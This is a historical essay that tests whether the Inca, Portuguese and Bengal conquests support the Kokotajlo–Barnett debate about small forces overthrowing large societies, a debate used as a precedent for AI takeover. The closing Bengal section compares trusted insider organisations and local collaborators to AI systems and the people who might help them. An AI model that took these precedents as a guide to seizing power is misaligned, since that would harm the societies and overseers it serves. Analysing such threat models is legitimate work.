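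The Spaniards attacked first, ambushing the emperor at the meeting, killing his retinue and taking him alive. His main army drew back and did not attempt a rescue. Kokotajlo suggests that the soldiers were afraid of the unfamiliar weapons and of getting the emperor killed.

Atahualpa gave orders from captivity for months, and his subjects obeyed them. They stripped the empire of treasure to deliver an enormous ransom in gold, after which the Spaniards executed him in 1533 on trumped-up charges. Moctezuma's influence had crumbled once Cortés seized him, but Atahualpa had just won a war and headed an administration used to carrying out one man's instructions. Macmillan points out that well-organised empires such as the Inca and the Aztec were more vulnerable to wholesale takeover than the fragmented Maya, whose independence the Spaniards did not fully crush until the end of the seventeenth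 century.

The ambush depended on surprise and on weapons and horses that the Incas had never faced, and owed little to local allies. On the march to Cuzco, however, Pizarro could use the civil war. He had killed Atahualpa, which gave Atahualpa's many enemies, including those who had backed Huascar, reason to welcome him. CIDRAP describes Pizarro aligning himself with factions opposed to Atahualpa, and Kokotajlo mentions an alliance with some Inca generals. Cuzco fell before the end of 1533.

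### Manco's revolt and the date of the conquest

At first the Spaniards ruled the empire through puppet emperors, chiefly Manco Inca, another member of the royal family, and put down rebellions in his name. In 1536 Manco escaped, raised an army and besieged Cuzco. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but they could not retake the city. His followers began to lose heart and desert, and he eventually withdrew.

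The Spaniards then fought each other in a civil war while still suppressing local revolts. Manco's successors held out in the jungle capital of Vilcabamba until the Spaniards took it in 1572, ending what World History Encyclopedia describes as a 36-year guerrilla war. The Spaniards had received reinforcements long before then. Lakeman (2025), in the blog post *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the number of Spanish soldiers at about 180 at first and eventually over 1,000.

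People therefore date the conquest anywhere from 1533 to 1572. By the test applied to Mexico, it was complete when the Incas no longer had a realistic chance of driving the Spaniards out.

That had not happened by 1533. Three years later the Incas could still destroy four relief columns, so they still had a chance, and Spanish rule through Manco lasted only as long as he cooperated. But 1572 is too late, since by then the Incas had been confined to a remote corner of their former empire for decades. The best date is probably when the siege failed. Afterwards the Spaniards fought each other, which gave their opponents an excellent opportunity to expel them, but nobody was able to do it.

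If this is right, the conquest took about five years rather than one, and the 168 men who captured the emperor and the capital did not complete it. A larger army with many Andean allies then kept what they had won. The Spanish force was still very small, since even 1,000 Spaniards would have been one for every 10,000 inhabitants.

### What a 90% loss would do to an empire

Kokotajlo and Barnett spent much of their exchange on how much weaker a society would be if an epidemic killed 90% of its population.

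Kokotajlo answered that allowing for disease would make his claim about ten times weaker. He had originally claimed that a force with a small advantage in technology and cunning could take over a region 10,000 times its size. The revised claim would be that it could take over a region 1,000 times its size in a time of chaos and disruption, which he thought was almost as striking. The survivors would still outnumber the invaders by several orders of magnitude.

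Barnett answered that a society that has lost nine in ten of its people hardly exists as a civilisation, and that its chain of command would be in chaos. He thought an Inca expedition could have conquered Madrid if 90% of Spaniards had died. Kokotajlo disagreed, because the Incas would have lacked the technology and experience. Barnett later gave further reasons why an epidemic might harm cooperation more than an equally deadly war. People who do not understand a disease may blame one another for it, whereas an external enemy tends to unite them. Disease also leaves many survivors disabled.

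Another participant said that Kokotajlo thought a society that lost 90% of its population would lose roughly 90% of its power, while Barnett thought it would lose 99.9% or more, mainly because people could no longer coordinate. Barnett said this summarised his position fairly well.

Ten million inhabitants against 168 Spaniards is a ratio of about 60,000 to one. A tenfold loss of strength reduces this to the equivalent of about 6,000 to one, and Kokotajlo's point still holds. A thousandfold loss reduces it to about 60 to one. If one inhabitant in twenty could fight, that is three warriors for each Spaniard, a disadvantage that horses and steel could easily overcome. Barnett's point also holds if his figure is right, because such a victory would show very little about what a small force can do to a functioning society.

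To see what happens at lower death rates, suppose that a society's strength depends on the surviving share of its population raised to some power. Kokotajlo's view corresponds to a power of one, and Barnett's to a power of three, because a tenth cubed is a thousandth. Neither proposed a formula, and a society might hold together up to some threshold of deaths and then collapse, but the exercise shows how much the argument depends on the 90% figure.

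| Share of the population lost | Effective ratio if strength falls in step with numbers | Effective ratio if strength falls with the cube of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 to 1 | 60,000 to 1 |
| 30% | 42,000 to 1 | 20,000 to 1 |
| 50% | 30,000 to 1 | 7,400 to 1 |
| 90% | 6,000 to 1 | 60 to 1 |

The two views differ by a factor of 100 at a 90% loss and by a factor of four at a 50% loss, where the Spaniards remain vastly outnumbered even on the harsher assumption.

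### How many had died by 1532?

Barnett took his figure from an encyclopedia article, according to which smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Estimates near 90% more commonly cover two continents, several diseases and a much longer period. Dunham, in a news agency report on the new genomes, cites some estimates that smallpox and other viral diseases killed roughly 90% of all Indigenous people in the Americas.

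Cook lists eight major epidemics, or clusters of them, in the Andean region during the sixteenth century. He estimates that the first, from 1524 to 1528, killed 30% to 50% of the population, and he thinks this made Pizarro's victory relatively easy. The second, which he lists as measles, ran from 1531 to 1533 and may have reached the southern highlands before Pizarro marched to Cajamarca. The other six came later, beginning with typhus and pneumonic plague in 1546.

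The archaeologist Alan Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the population had fallen by about 50% in about thirty years. Combining this with Cook's range for the first epidemic gives a total loss of 65% to 75% by the 1570s, not counting deaths in the wars of the 1530s. A figure near 90% might be right for the whole century, but it cannot be right for 1532 if these estimates are even roughly correct. Covey also attributes part of the later decline to forced labour, hunger and violence under Spanish rule, which resulted from the conquest and so cannot help explain it.

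The true figure for 1532 could be well below Cook's. Nobody has a count of the dead, and much of what the khipus recorded was lost before anyone wrote it down. Cieza's 200,000 deaths, taken literally, would be 2% of 10 million people, although a chronicler's round number deserves little trust either. If the disease was not smallpox, there is less reason to assume the death rates usual for smallpox in a population with no previous exposure. Archaeologists have not found the bodies that such a catastrophe should have left. Khrystyne Tschinkel, a bioarchaeologist who reviewed the genetic study before publication, told CIDRAP that it was "very odd" to have so much death and no information on it outside colonial accounts. Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026) describes another study of this missing evidence. Graves are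 easy to miss and smallpox does not always mark bones, so the lack of bodies does not prove that the toll was low.

Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about the 90% figure. He suggested in the exchange that the loss at the time was nearer 50%, the top of Cook's range.

Events in 1532 also count against Barnett's account of how disease helped the Spanish. Atahualpa's 40,000 soldiers had lived through the epidemic, so the odds of 240 to one at Cajamarca already include its effects, and reducing them again for disease would count it twice. The Inca chain of command also still worked. Two rival governments had kept armies in the field for years, and Atahualpa, the winner, could have gold brought to Cajamarca even while he was a prisoner. Pizarro benefited because Inca officials still obeyed their emperor.

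### An ordinary civil war or an exceptional one?

Kokotajlo argued that disease was not essential, because the same thing would have happened without it if the Aztec and Inca empires had simply been 90% smaller and in the middle of a civil war. Barnett had a better reply to this than his argument about numbers. He asked why the civil war would still have happened. If an epidemic caused it, removing the epidemic removes the war too, and Pizarro would have met one emperor with an undivided empire. Kokotajlo's registered prediction about disease in Peru, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, has the same gap, since it replaces disease with a naturally smaller population but keeps the condition that "a bloody civil war had happened".

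Kokotajlo answered that ordinary wars and rebellions produce willing allies often enough. Barnett thought this war was extreme and unusual, mainly because he believed that 60% to 90% of the population had died. The mortality estimates show that this reason is weak, but there are better reasons for his view.

The disease killed Huayna Capac and his chosen heir at almost the same time. The war that followed divided the empire between two claimants and lasted for years. Pizarro arrived just as it ended, when the winner, Atahualpa, was not yet crowned and was far from the capital, and the losers had not had time to make peace with him. A few years earlier Pizarro would have faced Huayna Capac, whose authority nobody seriously contested, and a few years later Atahualpa might have been secure. Civil wars may be common, but very few invasions begin just as one ends.

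Kokotajlo is right on a broader point, that empires which grow quickly by force usually contain people who want to be rid of them. Some provinces the Incas had conquered were in rebellion, and subjects resented the tribute and labour they owed Cuzco. Cortés found similar resentment in Mexico without any war of succession. Such resentment does not depend on an epidemic either, and an invader could expect to find it in many places.

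How much Pizarro needed the rarer condition, a succession war, is harder to settle. The siege of 1536 is a partial test, because the war between Huascar and Atahualpa was over by then. Manco united enough of the country to attack the Spaniards in Cuzco and destroy the forces sent to help them. The Spaniards survived, which suggests that they could hold Peru without a succession war. But they already held the capital, which they had taken with help from people the war had turned against Atahualpa. Pizarro never had to reach Cuzco through an undivided empire, so his success does not show that ordinary discontent would have been enough.

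## The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, 1505–1515

Epidemics weakened the societies conquered in both American cases, so neither case shows how a small force fares without that advantage. Afonso de Albuquerque's campaigns in Asia avoid this problem, and they were Kokotajlo's first answer to Barnett's objection about disease. Kokotajlo inferred from them that disease might have helped the Spaniards without being strictly necessary.

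Asia was also a harder test of European weapons. The Portuguese faced enemies with guns and steel swords, whereas the Spaniards in the Americas had faced wooden clubs and obsidian blades (Subrahmanyam and Parker 2008, *Arms and the Asian*).

### First battles, 1500–1509

Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498. Rulers around the Indian Ocean generally taxed merchants and otherwise left them alone, but the Portuguese came prepared to fight for the trade. In 1500 their king instructed the commander of the next fleet to stay out of reach of hostile ships and use only artillery to force them to surrender.

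Eighteen Portuguese vessels fought about 90 Indian ones off India's south-west coast in 1502. The Portuguese sailed through the Indian fleet in a line, fired their guns, reloaded with pre-measured bags of powder, then turned and did it again. They aimed the heavy guns at the waterline and the lighter ones at the masts and the people on deck. Several Indian ships sank. The Indians fired back, but their guns were too small to damage the Portuguese hulls.

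On land the odds are harder to establish. In 1504 the ruler of Calicut attacked the neighbouring port of Cochin, where the Portuguese had an ally and a new fortress. Some chroniclers describe 80,000 attackers against about 100 Portuguese. The historian Roger Lee de Jesus, in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (2021), thinks these numbers are heavily exaggerated. He puts the attackers at 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130, alongside Cochin's small army. His figures lower the ratio of attackers to Portuguese from 800 to one to less than 40 to one, before counting Cochin's army. The terrain also helped the defenders, because rivers and swamps forced the attackers through narrow openings where guns and boats could stop them.

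An epidemic then added to Calicut's losses, but it struck one army in one campaign and did far less damage than smallpox did in Mexico.

In 1505 the king sent out a viceroy, Francisco de Almeida. In 1508, at Chaul, a fleet from Mamluk Egypt defeated a squadron under Almeida's son Lourenço. Ships from Kerala and from Diu, a port in Gujarat, fought alongside the Egyptians. The Portuguese ran short of gunpowder, and according to one contemporary account a heavy gun from the Diu contingent holed Lourenço's ship at the waterline.

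The viceroy beat the same Mamluk-led force off Diu in February 1509. De Jesus credits the viceroy's broadside guns, which sank a galley. Subrahmanyam and Parker think the Mamluks' main problem was that their allies from Diu abandoned them. Both explanations could be true, and the earlier Portuguese defeat is a reason to give the second some weight. Portuguese ships and guns were presumably much the same in both years, so they were not superior enough to win without powder or against a united enemy.

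### Albuquerque's four ports

Albuquerque took over as governor in 1509. He had about a thousand European soldiers, and more reinforcements and support from home than Cortés or Pizarro had. He also won allies by exploiting local conflicts, and Kokotajlo calls these allies "crucial to his success". Cochin and Cannanore, another port on the same coast, had already joined the Portuguese, partly because the Portuguese were strong at sea.

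Goa, on an island off India's west coast, belonged to Bijapur, a sultanate formed when a larger one broke up in the late fifteenth century. Albuquerque captured it in late 1510, on his second attempt. Both sides used artillery. An Italian who fought for the Portuguese reported that they killed about 2,000 defenders, nearly all of them Turks or renegade Christians. His numbers may be unreliable, but the defenders were clearly already familiar with guns.

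After taking Malacca in 1511, Albuquerque returned to find that Bijapur's troops had seized a fort at Benasterim, on the island of Goa. He expected to retake it with his ships' guns, but they had little effect on the walls, and the garrison had cannon of its own. So in 1512 he fought on land, with mixed formations of pikemen and arquebusiers, who carried an early type of long gun. Veterans of the wars in Italy had brought this way of fighting east, and his men had trained in it. They advanced with some light cavalry, the enemy retreated, and the fort surrendered. The Portuguese had beaten well-armed opponents on land, though within reach of the sea.

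In 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea. The commanders could not control the assault, and it failed. De Jesus takes the defeat as clear evidence that the Portuguese advantage shrank when naval power was not involved. Albuquerque's last conquest was Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, in 1515, the year he died.

These dates do not fit Kokotajlo's statement that Albuquerque had completed the plan of 1506 by 1513. By the end of that year he held Goa and Malacca, had failed at Aden and had not yet taken Hormuz. If the plan meant seizing a set of strategic ports, he had largely carried it out by 1515, but he still lacked Aden, which mattered because the Red Sea was one of the main routes for Asian goods reaching the Mediterranean.

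Albuquerque never came close to ensuring that "no one else can trade there", which Kokotajlo describes as the purpose of the plan. In the decade after Diu, Muslim merchants from Kerala kept trading with Gujarat, the Red Sea and southern Arabia despite every Portuguese attempt to stop them. Later in the century, the sultans of Aceh, in Sumatra, built up a navy and sent spices to the Red Sea through the Maldives.

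### Why the advantage stopped near the shore

J. C. Sharman, in *Gunboat Diplomacy*, a paper on the use of naval force for profit, attributes European success at sea to cannon, hulls and rigging. Asian sailors had long put guns on ships, but they used them against crews, while European cannon could sink the ship itself. European hulls, built for the rougher North Atlantic, could withstand the smaller Asian guns, whereas shipbuilders in some parts of Asia did not use iron nails. Better rigging let the Europeans sail closer to the wind, so they could often choose when to fight and when to leave.

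The advantages reinforced one another. Portuguese ships could sink an enemy from a distance, and their rigging let them keep that distance. A larger fleet normally wins by surrounding and boarding a smaller one, which the Portuguese could often prevent. Numbers therefore mattered much less at sea than they would have on an open plain.

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that the monsoon also helped the Portuguese. The wind around India blows from the south-west for half the year and from the north-east for the rest, so merchants sailed with it on regular yearly circuits. A navy that knows when and where merchants must sail needs fewer ships to catch them.

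On the coast, the Portuguese could land quickly, attack and get back to their ships before a larger army arrived. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, a textbook chapter, adds that their naval guns could devastate coastal fortifications, though the failure at Benasterim shows that they could not always do so. Sharman notes that Europeans lost much of their naval advantage close to shore and in rivers, where Asian and African forces beat them fairly regularly.

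Holding a port required a fortress. Subrahmanyam and Parker regard the European artillery fortress, whose geometric design helped defenders withstand cannon, as the one innovation that proved useful everywhere. But it cannot explain how Albuquerque's forts survived their first decades, because according to de Jesus the Portuguese built their first bastioned front in Asia only in 1546–47, at Diu. He attributes the Portuguese garrison's survival in the two great sieges of Diu, in 1538 and 1546, to supplies that arrived by sea. A besieging army could not starve the garrison unless it also controlled the water.

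A later campaign shows how close to their boats the Portuguese had to stay to keep their advantage. In 1547 Governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men near Broach, in Gujarat, to fight the sultan, who had around 5,000 men with cavalry, field guns and war elephants. Castro was outnumbered by less than three to one, far better odds than Pizarro faced at Cajamarca. The Gujaratis began to fall back and the Portuguese followed, until Castro realised that the sultan was drawing them away from their boats. He returned to the landing place and waited, but the sultan would not fight near the river.

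The Portuguese technical lead did not last long on land either. In 1513 Albuquerque told the king that Goa was making better iron guns than Germany.

### Tolls and territory

Albuquerque captured chokepoints, places where ships had to pass or stop. Whoever controls a chokepoint can tax or block traffic without governing the places it comes from. The Portuguese required every ship in the Indian Ocean to buy a pass, and plundered, captured or sank ships without one. Sharman compares this to a protection racket, because merchants were paying the Portuguese not to attack them. The Portuguese also bombarded or blockaded small coastal states until they paid tribute or accepted poor terms of trade.

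By 1518 the king earned more from spices than from the whole of Portugal. But much trade escaped Portuguese control, because the ocean was vast and the Portuguese had few ships. Singh (2017), in *Indian ports and European powers*, concludes that force and monopolies never gave Europeans total domination of the Indian Ocean.

The achievement was much smaller in territory and population. The *Estado da Índia*, as the Portuguese called their Asian empire, was a network of ports, forts and trading posts connected by sea, and it rarely sent armies inland. According to Macmillan, the Portuguese took their main bases by force from "small and weak states", except for Macao, which they gained through bribery and negotiation. That description fits Mombasa or Hormuz better than Goa, which belonged to Bijapur, a substantial power that fought to get the city back. But even after losing Goa, Bijapur's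 sultan still controlled the rest of his kingdom.

Control of trade did give the Portuguese some influence inland. To fight its neighbours, Bijapur needed horses from the Persian Gulf and sulphur for gunpowder, and both came through the Portuguese. In the 1540s Castro used this dependence to press the sultan for peace. He could make the war damaging for the sultan, but he could not appoint the sultan's officials, collect his taxes or command his army. Cortés and Pizarro eventually took over such powers in the American empires.

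### Ordinary success or an astonishing one?

Barnett disputed few of the facts. As he understood it, Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports rather than conquered civilisations. Since successful military campaigns are common in history, he considered this one neither unique nor indicative of an AI takeover.

Kokotajlo questioned whether it mattered if the targets were ports or civilisations. He argued that Albuquerque had conquered a great deal while vastly outnumbered, which showed that relative army size is a poor guide to who will win when one side has better technology and strategy. He added that Malacca was itself a civilisation, a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had.

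He is right that the case counts against predicting wars from troop numbers alone, and Malacca is his best example, because Albuquerque captured a whole state there. But capturing ports is weak evidence that the Portuguese could have conquered a civilisation. A port's defenders have to win on the waterfront, where the Portuguese were strongest. To overthrow an inland empire, Albuquerque would have had to march beyond the range of his ships, which Castro refused to do at Broach.

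Comparing Albuquerque's thousand men with the population of an empire also assumes that the empire used its strength against him. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* gives reasons to doubt this. He argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over other societies in the early modern period. According to the publisher's summary on London Review Bookshop's page for the book, he attributes European expansion to disease in the Americas, their deference to strong Asian and African states, and a supremacy at sea that they won "by default", because land-oriented states cared little about naval war and trade.

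The paper gives evidence for the last point. One Gujarati ruler called wars at sea "merchants' affairs" that did not affect the prestige of kings. The Mughals, who ruled much of India later in the century, found it cheaper to bribe Europeans than to build a navy. Not all rulers who neglected sea power lacked the means for it. Ming China sent expeditions of up to 26,000 people as far as Arabia and East Africa between 1405 and 1433, before its rulers lost interest.

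Sharman's account explains why the great land powers let the Portuguese stay, but "default" understates the fighting. The Mamluks sent a fleet across the Arabian Sea to stop the Portuguese and at first beat them. In 1538 the Ottomans sent the largest Indian Ocean expedition of the century against them. Sharman accepts that Europeans had a marked tactical advantage and consistently won naval battles. De Jesus warns that it is too simple to see Asian rulers as uninterested in trade, and his account of Albuquerque's pike formations partly contradicts Sharman's claim that Europeans fought almost entirely differently overseas than at home. Even so, no large Asian state made a sustained effort to drive the Portuguese from the ocean. The indifference of stronger powers helped make Portuguese success possible, as did political division along the coast, which gave the Portuguese allies.

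The Portuguese had favourable conditions even without an epidemic on the American scale, which weakens Kokotajlo's use of the case against Barnett. The case shows that Europeans could win impressive victories overseas without mass death from disease, but Barnett's claim was about the fall of empires, and Albuquerque did not overthrow one.

The contrast with America does not prove Barnett right either. Subrahmanyam and Parker write that 168 men and 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire the way Pizarro's party brought down the Incas. Indian armies had not suffered an epidemic like those in Mexico and Peru, and they also had cavalry, steel and guns. Any of these differences could have kept a small European force on the coast.

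Kokotajlo saw that the Portuguese case could not support his thesis by itself, because his argument against coincidence needed all three conquerors. He conceded that if disease explained the victories of Cortés and Pizarro, luck or genius could explain Albuquerque's "without stretching credibility". He rejected that explanation because he still thought technology and strategy explained most of the conquerors' success in America.

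Albuquerque's conquests show that a force with a narrow advantage, effective mainly at sea and within reach of its ships, can seize and hold chokepoints without an epidemic and profit from them for decades. The Portuguese kept many of theirs until the Dutch took them in the seventeenth century. But Bijapur and Gujarat remained under their own sultans. The East India Company's later conquest of Bengal, by contrast, is an example of a small force overthrowing a large society without a great epidemic.

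## The East India Company in Bengal, 1757–1765

When Barnett objected that the Portuguese had taken only ports, Kokotajlo replied that other Europeans later conquered India. Barnett answered that they did so centuries afterwards, with a large technological lead and "vast armadas". Kokotajlo thought the armadas resulted from successful colonisation rather than causing it. He cited the battle of Plassey in 1757, where the British East India Company, a trading firm, defeated the ruler of Bengal's much larger army.

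Eight years after Plassey, the Company held the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* calls India's richest province. Bengal had perhaps 30 million people around 1770, so the roughly 3,000 men who fought for the Company at Plassey were about one for every 10,000 inhabitants, the ratio in Kokotajlo's original claim.

### A century of preparation

The Company knew Bengal far better than Cortés knew Mexico. According to K. M. Mohsin and Sushil Chaudhury's *Palashi, The Battle of* in Banglapedia, it had settled there in the early 1650s and paid the Mughal emperors' officials a small yearly sum in place of duties. It built Fort William at Calcutta, and in 1717 the emperor granted it duty-free trade and the right to buy 38 more villages.

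The Company also had experience in installing rulers. From 1746 it and its French rival backed opposing candidates for the throne of Arcot in south India. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bengal, acquisition of*, the Company's change from a trading to a political power began there. Robert Clive, a former clerk, became known during that contest by seizing the town of Arcot in 1751 with fewer than 600 men and holding it through a siege. His career fits Kokotajlo's guess that experience gave European conquerors part of their advantage.

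The Company was still vulnerable despite its experience. In June 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta. He objected to the Company's new fortifications, the abuse of its trading privileges and the shelter it gave his fugitive subjects. Clive and Admiral Charles Watson brought an expedition from Madras and retook the city in January 1757. A month later Clive attacked the nawab's camp with about 2,000 men, and the nawab signed a treaty restoring the Company's privileges. At that stage the Company could force concessions from him but could not remove him.

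### A ruler short of friends

A nawab was in theory the Mughal emperor's governor, but by the 1750s the empire was collapsing and Bengal's nawabs ruled for themselves. Siraj ud-Daulah could expect no help from Delhi, which an Afghan army sacked early in 1757. He feared the Afghans would invade Bengal next and sent many of his best soldiers to guard against them. The Marathas, a confederacy that had raided Bengal repeatedly in the 1740s, threatened him from the west.

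He had ruled only since April 1756 and was in his early twenties. World History Encyclopedia calls him a surprising choice to succeed his grandfather, who had himself taken the throne by force. The Daily Star (2022) points out that the British and their Bengali allies shaped the history of him after overthrowing him, so his reputation for recklessness and cruelty calls for some caution.

The Jagat Seths, the leading bankers of Bengal, also wanted the nawab gone, because the head of the family feared that he would seize its wealth. According to the historian William Dalrymple, the bankers offered the Company more than £4 million, plus 110,000 rupees a month towards its troops.

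### Who made the plot?

In early June 1757, Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's chief generals, signed a secret agreement under which the Company would make him nawab and he would pay it heavily. The conspirators drew up a fake second treaty to deceive Umichand, a merchant who was demanding a share.

In *The Battle of Plassey*, his report to the Company that July, Clive wrote that the nawab's officers "made overtures to us". Watson gave a similar account in a letter that The London Gazette printed in February 1758. He wrote that leading men at court formed a confederacy and that Mir Jafar revealed it to William Watts, a Company official, whose letters of 26 and 28 April brought the news to Calcutta. Clive and Watson had just helped to depose a ruler with whom the Company had a treaty, so it suited them to say that his own subjects had invited them.

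Chaudhury disputes their account. In *The Road to Plassey*, a Daily Star excerpt from a 1998 paper, he argues that the British engineered the plot and had to keep pressing the courtiers to stay in it. The dates support him. In October 1756 the Company's council at Madras told the expedition to join with anyone in Bengal who was dissatisfied with the nawab or had a claim to his throne. On 9 April 1757 Luke Scrafton, another Company official, urged a colleague to settle on a plan and imagined "a nawab devoted to them". The Company's committee in Calcutta adopted the overthrow as policy on 23 April, three days before the first of the letters Watson mentions. The first candidate for the throne was a different officer, Yar Latif Khan, and Watts later told his father that he himself had approached Mir Jafar.

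In its October instructions, the Madras council told the expedition to look for allies among the nawab's opponents. A different version of the story has circulated in the AI debate. A reader who suggested Clive to Kokotajlo as a further precedent wrote that Clive had orders to set up a modest trading post and keep out of local politics.

But Mohsin and Chaudhury accept that a group of courtiers was already trying to remove the nawab, and The Daily Star's 2022 account dates the conspiracy to before Clive reached Bengal. Both sides can be largely right. The British did not create the hostility at court that made the conspiracy possible, but they did much to turn it into an agreement with a candidate, terms and a date.

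The nawab had a chance to stop the plot. He dismissed Mir Jafar around 9 June, and loyal officers urged him to strike at once. Others, some of them in the plot, advised a reconciliation, and the nawab and Mir Jafar swore oaths to each other on the Koran. Jean Law, who ran the French trading post near the capital, thought the British would probably not have dared to march if the nawab had arrested the plotters. Chaudhury suggests the nawab hesitated because arresting Mir Jafar could have split the army just as the British were coming. Sparing Mir Jafar kept the army nominally united but left a large part of it under commanders who had agreed to betray the nawab.

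### How many fought at Plassey

Clive reported that he had about 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 sepoys (Indian infantry in the Company's service) and eight guns. He estimated that the nawab had more than forty cannon, many of them far heavier than his own, and 50,000 men, which is about 17 to one, though most of them took no part in the fighting.

| Estimate of the nawab's men who fought | Number | Odds against 3,000 |
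|---|---|---|
| Watson, leaving out the troops of Mir Jafar and another plotter, Rai Durlabh | about 20,000 | 7 to 1 |
| Banglapedia, where about two-thirds of the army stood by | about 17,000 of Clive's 50,000 | 6 to 1 |
| Later accounts of the division under the loyal general Mir Mardan | about 12,000 | 4 to 1 |

Even these men did not all fight at close quarters. Watson wrote that few died, because they "only stood a Cannonading". The two sides exchanged fire from eight in the morning on 23 June, while Clive's men sheltered behind mud banks in a grove. Then a rainstorm soaked the nawab's powder. The British had covered theirs with tarpaulins, and they drove back troops who advanced believing that Clive's guns were useless too.

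In the afternoon a cannon ball killed Mir Mardan. The nawab begged Mir Jafar for help, and Mir Jafar advised him to stop fighting until morning, then sent word of this to Clive. The British attacked as the nawab's men withdrew, and by five o'clock his army had fled. Clive reported 22 dead on his side and about 500 on the other, or 1% of the army he thought he had faced.

Clive had marched without knowing whether Mir Jafar would keep the bargain. Watts had warned that the plotters would probably "stand neutral" and join whoever won. During the battle, Clive's men fired on a large body of troops that kept hovering on their right, and learned only afterwards that they were allies. These troops did nothing for Clive in the battle beyond staying neutral, but that was enough for him to win.

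The Company's leaders doubted that Clive could win without Mir Jafar's defection. On 11 June the committee in Calcutta wanted to march quickly because, if the nawab discovered the plot, the Company would have to fight "the united force of the country" alone. On 19 June Clive told the committee he would not cross the river to Plassey unless Mir Jafar joined him, and he was already considering the Marathas as substitute allies. He crossed three days later, relying on a message from Mir Jafar. The Company probably needed the defection to win at Plassey, although it might have won a different battle with a larger force or other allies.

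The conspiracy was not sufficient by itself either. The plotters had wanted a new nawab but had not dared to fight for one. They needed an army willing to take the first risk, and the Company could supply 3,000 disciplined soldiers with good field guns at a price the courtiers were ready to pay.

### From a client ruler to the diwani

Victory at Plassey gave the Company a client ruler and a large debt owed to it, and removed its French competitors from Bengal. The emperor did not grant the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect a province's revenue on his behalf, until eight years later, after another war.

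Clive put Mir Jafar on the throne within a week of the battle, and a party led by Mir Jafar's son killed Siraj ud-Daulah soon afterwards. The treasury held much less than the British expected, so Mir Jafar began his reign in debt to the army that had installed him. Watson reported that a third of the promised sum had already gone to Calcutta, that more would soon bring the total to half, and that the rest would follow over three years.

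Mir Jafar soon tried to escape British control. In 1759 he encouraged the Dutch East India Company to send troops against the British, who defeated them that November near Chinsurah. Kokotajlo had asked why local rulers did not play Europeans off against one another. Two nawabs of Bengal did try, as Siraj ud-Daulah had earlier sought help from the French, but the British were able to beat both the French and the Dutch.

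The Company replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim in 1760, went to war with Mir Qasim in 1763 and restored Mir Jafar. Mir Qasim then allied with the emperor, Shah Alam II, and with Shuja ud-Daula, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. In October 1764, about 7,000 Company men under Hector Munro defeated the allies' army of about 40,000 at Buxar, losing nearly 300 killed and 500 wounded.

Buxar is better evidence of military superiority than Plassey. The Company was outnumbered about six to one, close to the real odds at Plassey, but this time it beat an opposing coalition in a hard battle without relying on most of the enemy to stand aside. By then, however, the Company had been the strongest power in Bengal for seven years, with a nawab of its own choosing, and was no longer a small expedition trying to enter.

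On 12 August 1765 Shah Alam made the Company his diwan for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Some accounts give 16 August, the date of a separate treaty with Awadh. The emperor remained sovereign in name, and the seal on a 1779 document, now in a collection at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, still described the English as his diwan.

By the test applied to Mexico and Peru, the Company conquered Bengal in about 1764, when it defeated the coalition that might have driven it out. After the Company's victory in 1757, Bengal's rulers still had a realistic chance of reversing the result, and they spent the next seven years looking for a way to do so.

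### An army paid for by the province

About two-thirds of Clive's men at Plassey were already Indian. The Company mainly needed money to recruit more Indian soldiers, and after 1757 an increasing share of that money came from the people it had defeated. Mir Jafar paid his debt and also had Company troops in his service, whose officers drew double the usual field allowance while they served him.

The treaty with Awadh worked on the same principle. Under the terms in eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text*, Shuja ud-Daula recovered most of his lands but had to pay 5 million rupees within thirteen months towards the cost of the war he had lost. He would also pay the extra expense of any Company troops he needed in future. The Company gained money and a buffer state without governing Awadh.

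After the diwani, the Company no longer had to rely on such payments. It used Bengal's taxes to finance both trade and military operations, according to Cast in Stone's *1765, The Grant of Diwani*. The National Army Museum describes how Clive helped turn the Company's army into a formidable European-style force, and how the Company then used its revenue and troops to push the French and Dutch out of the rest of India. Taxes paid for soldiers who won the Company more territory to tax. The revenue of 1765 came too late to explain the victory of 1764, but it does explain how the Company could later conquer regions that would have overwhelmed Clive's 3,000 men.

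Cortés also drew most of his strength from the country he attacked, but his allies had their own rulers and could leave him. The Company's soldiers, by contrast, depended on it for their wages. Relying on paid soldiers also had risks. When Clive cut the field allowance in 1766, some 200 European officers agreed to resign together.

### What each side can take from Bengal

Kokotajlo is right that the Company conquered Bengal without a vast armada. He guessed that the technological gap at Plassey was smaller than the gap in Mexico. The weapons at Plassey support his guess, since the nawab had more and heavier guns than the British, with French gunners to work them. The British were stronger mostly in drill and in handling their artillery. Ghulam Husain Khan, a Bengali historian writing in 1781, thought Europeans had no equals at firing with both "order and rapidity".

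Calling the victor a private company leaves out the help it had from the British state. Watson's Royal Navy ships had helped take the French fort at Chandernagore in March 1757. He garrisoned the fort so that Clive could take more Europeans inland, lent him fifty seamen as gunners and stationed a 20-gun ship on the river to protect his communications. The National Army Museum counts 600 soldiers of a regular British regiment in Clive's army, about a fifth of the total. Britain did not direct the conquest, though. In January 1759 Clive wrote to William Pitt, the minister running the war with France, to ask whether the nation would support the Company if it gained control of India (the British Library's catalogue describes the letter), but Pitt was not encouraging.

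The Company's long residence in Bengal matters more to the comparison than its ships. Before the campaign began, it already had a fort, trading partners, credit and men at court. Its success is therefore weak evidence about newcomers who must learn a society's politics on arrival, and better evidence about organisations that a society has admitted because they are useful and that know which of its leaders want a change of ruler. The comparison with AI systems, and with the people who might choose to help them, depends on AI systems having similar access and knowledge.

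Bengal shows that a small force can begin the overthrow of a large and wealthy state without an epidemic, which removes one objection to Kokotajlo's thesis. Barnett's objection that a modest edge is seldom sufficient by itself still stands, because the Company needed a divided court in 1757 and could draw on Bengal's resources by 1764.

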